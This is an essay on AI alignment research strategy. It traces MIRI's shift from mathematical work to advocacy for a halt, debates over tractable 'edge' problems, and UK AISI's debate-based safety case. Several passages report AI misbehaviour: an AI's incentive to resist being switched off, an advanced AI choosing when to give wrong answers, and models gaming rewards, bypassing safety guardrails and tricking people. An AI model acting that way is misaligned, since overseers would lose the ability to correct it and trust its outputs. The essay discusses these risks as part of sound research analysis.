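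Steinhardt's versions were precise, and he thought known techniques could probably handle the simplest ones. But each left out an AI's incentive to avoid being switched off, which had made the question worth asking. He concluded that the hard version depended on several other problems, and said he would look among them for an important one with few prerequisites. Yudkowsky called this reasonable and said that one gets from Friendly AI to the shutdown button in much the same way.

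### A large field or a small team

In 2011 Muehlhauser put his hopes in large numbers of people, but in 2013 MIRI concentrated on a small group working on logic and decision theory. A reader who took the 2011 essay as a criticism of Yudkowsky could well have wondered what had changed.

Karnofsky made a similar objection in October. He told MIRI that the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it needed to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics working independently. He also thought that much of the work should wait for better AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that he could not picture a future in which everybody knew how to build a Friendly AI but, five years earlier, nobody had known how to build an AI that was merely powerful.

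*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* raised the question again on LessWrong in late 2013. It argued that people give lone geniuses too much credit, and asked why Yudkowsky thought a small organization could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. It quoted his view that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, which is nearly the opposite of what Muehlhauser described in 2011.

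Muehlhauser agreed about the bias and repeated his earlier passage on histories that compress time. He also doubted that, in the most likely good outcome, MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself. He had helped move MIRI to technical research for other reasons. He thought the world would be better off if more publishable safety research were available when powerful AI came near. He also thought some strategic questions, such as how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than any other AI, could probably be answered only by trying. Finally, technical work attracted very able young people and interested academics. He said Timothy Gowers was discussing MIRI's first mathematical result online within hours.

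These reasons fit a small team that hopes to start a larger field. His other argument fits the 2011 essay less well. He suspected that the easiest way to build a powerful AI was to use a lot of people and computing power, and that the result would probably not be safe. A more careful project might build one first through philosophical insight. Since large organizations weren't looking for philosophical ability, MIRI and its allies might gather a surprisingly large share of the best "mathematician-philosophers". One reader asked how anyone could measure that ability, and suspected that MIRI considered people good philosophers if they did philosophy its way.

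MIRI kept the advice about choosing tractable pieces and publishing partial results, and its workshops brought in outsiders. But it gave up most of the breadth, concentrating on a few questions in mathematical logic instead of exploring neuroscience, psychology and economics. It was also less sure about openness. Muehlhauser had urged people in 2011 to publish even their mistakes, but in October 2013 he raised the worry that somebody could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build a dangerous AI.

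### After the mathematics

The mathematical work continued for years and had successes. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI counted it as serious progress on at least two of its big open problems.

But MIRI's leaders lost confidence that research would make AI safe in time. In a strategy update at the end of 2020, MIRI reported that a newer, mostly unpublished line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and public communication ahead of research, and made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI the main goal. Later in 2024, MIRI parted ways with the team that worked on questions like tiling, explaining that Yudkowsky and Soares had become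 more pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. The two argued for a worldwide halt in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This history counts against the advice in one respect, because Muehlhauser's 2011 essay treats persistence as the main requirement and includes nothing on how fast small advances need to add up. Speed hardly mattered for the light bulb, but it did for MIRI's work. MIRI had noticed this difference by November 2013, when it quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of such work as "philosophy with a deadline", and its later decisions were largely about that deadline.

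### Uptake elsewhere

Outside MIRI, Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises on how to do the most good, adopted the advice most clearly. In *Announcing Rethink Priorities* (March 2018), Hurford and Davis promised to look for questions they could make meaningful progress on: "We'll hack away on the edges, so to speak." They linked the phrase to the 2011 post, but added safeguards that Muehlhauser had not. They aimed to get from first research to first publication in about a month, to keep every piece connected to the bigger question, and to close the project if it had no discernible impact within a year. Their first subjects, vaccines and campaigns for farmed animals, were far less confused than Friendly AI. The group's five-year review in 2023 linked to the post again.

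The incoming links listed under *Hack Away at the Edges* come from 14 posts and nine comments, dated from December 2011 to 30 November 2025. At least four of the posts are Muehlhauser's own, including the January 2012 post and both essays of 2013. Nine of the 14 date from 2012 to 2014, and two of the five later ones are about Rethink Priorities. People have kept finding the post for fourteen years, but the list suggests only a modest readership, and a link alone doesn't show that anyone changed how they worked.

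## Does work on tractable problems reach the core problem?

Much of the dispute over edge problems is about whether researchers know roughly where the core problem lies. In the usual streetlight joke, a drunk man searches for his wallet under a lamp even though he thinks he dropped it across the street. gworley's *Look Under the Light Post*, a LessWrong post that applies the joke to AI alignment, changes the story so that the man lost his keys somewhere on an eight-block walk home and has a real chance of seeing them only under the lamp. Searching there is less foolish if he has no idea where he lost them. People who believe they know roughly where the core problem lies think most of their colleagues are looking in the wrong place.

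Muehlhauser answered in 2013 that researchers, unlike the drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight, can find clues in the light and follow them into the dark. But people choose edge problems because they can make progress on them, and that alone is no reason to expect clues to the core problem. Holden Karnofsky had gone further in 2011, suggesting that it may often be best to stay under the light because good research has unplanned benefits. He suspected that the technology behind the internet had done more for political engagement in the United States than research on political engagement had. Muehlhauser was sympathetic, but he was asking how to solve a hard problem that somebody has already chosen, and unplanned benefits may not help solve that problem.

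### Guessing which fields will matter

Anyone who works on tractable problems has to guess which ones bear on the core problem, and in 2011 well-informed people guessed very differently. The commenter on *Hard problem?* who dismissed neuroscience put machine learning at the top of the same list of mostly useless fields, and saw more potential in pure mathematics. The commenter argued that even complete knowledge of the brain would not help, because nobody had the concepts to turn it into an account of human values. Another reader thought neuroscience might be the way to find out which wishes CEV should extrapolate.

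Muehlhauser had asked for a summary of what AI programmers knew about learning people's preferences. Preference learning has since become a standard way to train AI models. According to UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda by the British government's AI Security Institute, AI models do tasks, human judges say which results they prefer, and these judgments serve as a training signal. Developers came to this by other routes, so the case tests Muehlhauser's judgment, not his influence, and on that test he did better than the commenter.

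But preference learning became important for a narrower task than he had in mind. He wanted it for CEV, whereas the judges express only what they like now, with limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. UK AISI treats these systematic errors as an open problem. The commenter could still say that machine learning has not shown what an AI should value.

### Puzzles that keep people busy

Wei Dai worried in 2013 that researchers can keep working on a clear puzzle long after they have learned what they can from it. His example was the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is? Some philosophers say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing new. Others say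 1/3, because on average one waking in three follows heads.

Dai preferred to collect many ill-defined questions from one field and look for a single insight that answers them all. A vague question alone has too many possible answers, but very few may fit the whole collection. His own result was updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance a rule for what to do in every situation, called a policy. It picks the policy with the best expected result overall, rather than asking how probable something is from its current position.

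Suppose Beauty can accept a bet each time she wakes, winning *w* dollars if the coin landed heads and losing *l* dollars if it landed tails. After tails she bets twice, so always accepting is worth ½*w* − ½(2*l*) on average. She should accept if *w* > 2*l*, as if heads had probability 1/3. If the experimenters count only one bet per coin toss, always accepting is worth ½*w* − ½*l* on average, and she should accept if *w* > *l*, as if heads had probability 1/2. Once she knows how the bets work, she can choose well without settling which number is the true probability.

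Somebody replied that the people who worked on Sleeping Beauty and similar puzzles had supplied the questions that Dai's theory needed to answer. Dai agreed, but thought only the first few of the dozens of papers on Sleeping Beauty had helped. The two then found they hardly disagreed. In hindsight, the best course was to explore several puzzles and then look for a common answer, which is close to what Muehlhauser recommended, though it is hard to know when to move on.

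Another reader thought that such insights are very rare and can't be relied on for steady progress. Dai did not know whether the inventors of logic or information theory had been looking for one answer to many questions, so the historical evidence for his method is at least as weak as the evidence for Muehlhauser's.

### How a field can drift

Researchers can also forget why they took up an edge problem. A reader in 2013 imagined a computer scientist who sets out to settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in her field. She finds she needs some information theory first, keeps solving problems there, builds her reputation and never returns to P versus NP. The reader wondered whether this was the same problem as keeping an AI's goals stable while it modifies itself. The two problems are at least similar, since each new question replaces the last and may no longer serve the original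 purpose.

The reader of *Hack Away at the Edges* who thought most people overrate their ability to contribute also warned about whole fields. If funders pour money and people into a problem that seems impossibly hard, hoping that work at the edges will eventually add up, they may reward "cargo-cult work", which looks like science but makes no progress.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks something like this has happened to his field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he explains it mainly by selection. In his example, Alice, a new researcher, spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when the sensors people rely on have been tampered with. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue and the honest answer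 is supposed to win. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. The field can fill up with researchers like Bob in this way without anyone behaving badly.

As Wentworth says, this would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones. The model can explain why a field concentrates on easy problems, but it can't show that this is a mistake. He mostly relies on arguments made elsewhere for that claim.

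Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Carol, working on Alice's problem, briefly wonders whether people could do without reliable sensors. She sees no way to begin, flinches, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason for doing so, such as that future AIs will solve the hard version. This explanation is hard to test, because he expects Carol to have a reason whatever the truth is. One commenter doubted that such flinching happens much, since people gain respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another said that five years earlier, researchers had openly admitted that they avoided the real problems because they needed funding.

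Muehlhauser's old advice to publish mistakes would help a little. If Alice writes up her failure, the next person can start further along. Several of Wentworth's readers asked for more such reports. But a report of failure may not get Alice another year's salary. Funders also find it hard to tell who deserves support if good work shows no results for years.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because they know enough applied mathematics to see how to approach the problem, and keeping them mostly apart from the existing field. He blames the field's present state on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. A commenter citing figures from MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20 percent of its recent participants were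 undergraduates and that student groups ranked sixth among its main sources of applicants.

### The hard bits

Soares (2022) makes the objection more directly. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he goes through about a dozen people's plans and asks what each would solve. The hard bit, for him, is that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behavior does not. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having offspring, but humans became clever enough to invent birth control. Soares thinks nobody knows how to make an AI reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, through such a change. A plan to train AIs to be truthful therefore assumes a solution to this problem, and truth is a much trickier concept than diamond.

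Soares's exchange with Stuart Armstrong illustrates the disagreement. Armstrong's group worked on image classifiers that learn from pictures in which a facial expression always matches a written word. Such a classifier cannot tell whether the labels refer to the face or the word. The group wanted it to notice both possibilities and ask a human when it meets a smiling face with SAD written on it. Armstrong saw this as a small version of an AI whose goals must keep up with its growing understanding of the world. After years of work, he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had, perhaps temporarily, stopped yielding progress here, and that experiments would lead to new theory. Soares thought the tool was worth having, but that asking about unclear cases helps only if you can already get the AI to pursue the goal you indicate, which was the problem he wanted solved.

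Soares made an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, although he thought researchers were setting their targets too low. He made another for Wentworth's research on whether different minds tend to form the same concepts, because success there would solve a large part of the problem. He considered the problem "normally hard" and expected failure because so few people were attacking it. A hundred largely unrelated attempts by two hundred people would have given him some hope. Muehlhauser asked for about that many people, so the two differ more over what people should work on than over how many are needed.

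In reply to a critic, Wentworth proposed testing whether a result will still be relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem, given that solving the rest will change things nobody can predict. The test can rule out work that depends on the quirks of one current model. It is less help in choosing what to do, because a result can be very general and still not matter. For example, Löb's theorem will hold whatever kind of AI people build, but the obstacle that MIRI derived from it does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities.

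The critic's main argument was that people had made the same mistake about AI capabilities. Skeptics used to say that language models only learned surface patterns and that making them larger was not progress towards intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how performance improves with scale. Wentworth replied that most work in any field is bad, which he did not mind, but that in alignment the most *successful* work was bad. The two agreed more about interpretability, which Wentworth thought might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

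Another LessWrong writer developed the comparison in 2025, arguing that ChatGPT came from a chain of small changes. It was a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was a larger GPT-2, and so on. If the core of alignment needs insights far beyond anyone's reach, people have to start at the beginning of a similar chain, and nobody knows what the first step is. The writer accepts that most of the work will then be wasted.

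This is a good reply to anyone who demands that all research attack the core directly. But the writer concedes that people are unlikely to stumble on a way to align superhuman AI before they stumble on superhuman AI, and that is most of what Soares and Wentworth are worried about. The comparison is also weak because people who built larger language models could soon measure whether they were better, while nobody can test an alignment method on an AI that doesn't exist yet.

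Some of Wentworth's critics directed his charge at the theorists instead. One called theoretical research on AI agents "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's worst mistake had been waiting too long to experiment on real models. Another pointed out that the theorists' own lists of hard problems differ, so most of them must be wrong about something, and guessed that sticking with a doomed approach had done as much harm as choosing problems because they were tractable. This is probably the best answer to the streetlight objection, because theorists who disagree about which problems matter can't all be right that everyone else is working on the wrong ones. Defenders of theory replied that its idealizations, such as unlimited computing power, are normal in machine learning too. They also asked what experiments on present models could predict about a superintelligent one, and found the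 answers unconvincing.

### Do more researchers mean faster progress?

Even if everybody chose relevant problems, their results might not add up. Soares has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many researchers would not finish in a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with a promising vision takes a new direction, Yudkowsky's work and Paul Christiano's do not speed each other up, and adding Wentworth speeds up neither. Soares tried several ways to get such people to lead research in the same direction, but none worked, though he thought good support might double one person's speed.

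He illustrates the point with a deliberately crude model in which every direction would succeed after exactly 30 years. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first person starts, however many others join. He grants that real paths differ in length. How much extra people help depends on how widely the lengths differ. If, for example, path lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years and *n* people take separate paths, the shortest takes on average 20 + 20/(*n* + 1) years. That is 30 years for one person, 22 for nine and 20.2 for a hundred. The first few people account for most of the reduction, and adding more can't bring the time below 20 years. Large numbers help much more if some paths might be very short.

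This picture fits the argument in *Look Under the Light Post* that people know different things, so each can search a different area, and more searchers cover more ground. Muehlhauser hoped for more than broader coverage. He expected researchers to repair and combine one another's ideas, as the Polymath participants did, but the Polymath participants shared a single target.

### Splitting the problem on purpose

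Many people now work on technical AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. The figure comes from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and it is probably too low. One commenter noticed that the estimates for earlier years had all been revised upwards and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher.

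Only eight of the 600 work at organizations listed under agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents that MIRI used to pursue. About 120 work at organizations listed under interpretability. So the complaint that almost nobody works on the core problem is fair if solving it requires MIRI's sort of theory, but much less fair if interpretability can reach it.

In May 2025 UK AISI's alignment team published a plan for making such people's work add up. The team starts with a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe, and breaks it down until the gaps become questions for specialists in existing fields. Its first sketch is about using debate to train honest AI. A developer would have to defend four claims:

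- the AI systems have learned to play the debate game well;
- the game rewards correct answers when they play it well;
- the systems will behave similarly once people are using them;
- correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

One gap is the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute. A complexity theorist can work on this without a view on the future of AI. The team thinks that most of its questions are independent of one another, and that there are already enough problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

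Muehlhauser's 2011 essay offered no way to check that small steps led towards the core, whereas UK AISI gives each small problem a stated place in a larger argument. UK AISI also warns that researchers who cannot tell which problems are critical end up working on appealing or tractable ones. But the small problems matter only if the larger argument is sound. Debate is also what Wentworth had Bob working on, and the team chose honesty partly because it is more tractable than other aspects of alignment.

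The fourth claim also has a gap. The guarantees the team hopes for would allow a small share ε of wrong answers. Standard learning theory treats these errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI might choose when to make them. Researchers could therefore make ε very small and still leave the dangerous cases in place.

UK AISI has funded this approach. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that a fund launched in 2025 gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with support from governments, charities and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the research into questions for particular disciplines and suggests that readers skip to their own. It also warns that some areas are covered in more detail because the team and its collaborators happened to work on them, not because they matter more. UK AISI's *Computational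 Complexity Theory* expresses the hope that the right formal concept could suddenly make intractable problems tractable, as entropy did for information theory.

### AI researchers and the unsolved core

AI agents may soon do much of this work, and the pull of tractable problems could be even stronger for them. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that developers train models largely by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests. Such models would presumably be best at problems that have tests. One of Wentworth's readers predicted in December 2024 that this type of training would work well where answers are easy to check and poorly elsewhere. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the first half of that prediction. However, they show what AI can do, not which problems agents would pick for themselves.

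Mills also reports that more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, even bypassing safety guardrails if that raises the score. A confused problem may have no reliable test that would expose this. UK AISI wants to find out which parts of alignment people can safely hand to AI agents, and notes that even an honest agent could be wrong. Carol's hope that future AIs will solve the hard version therefore depends on someone being able to check their work.

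The companies do not think the core problem is solved. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills of the news site Axios reported in November 2026 that researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would trick them, at which point many existing safety methods would stop working.

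That is close to what Soares predicted in 2022. But people who defend incremental work also expect the core problem to stay unsolved for a long time, so the lack of a solution isn't strong evidence against their view. Better evidence would come from seeing whether a safety method developed on weak models still works on much stronger ones.
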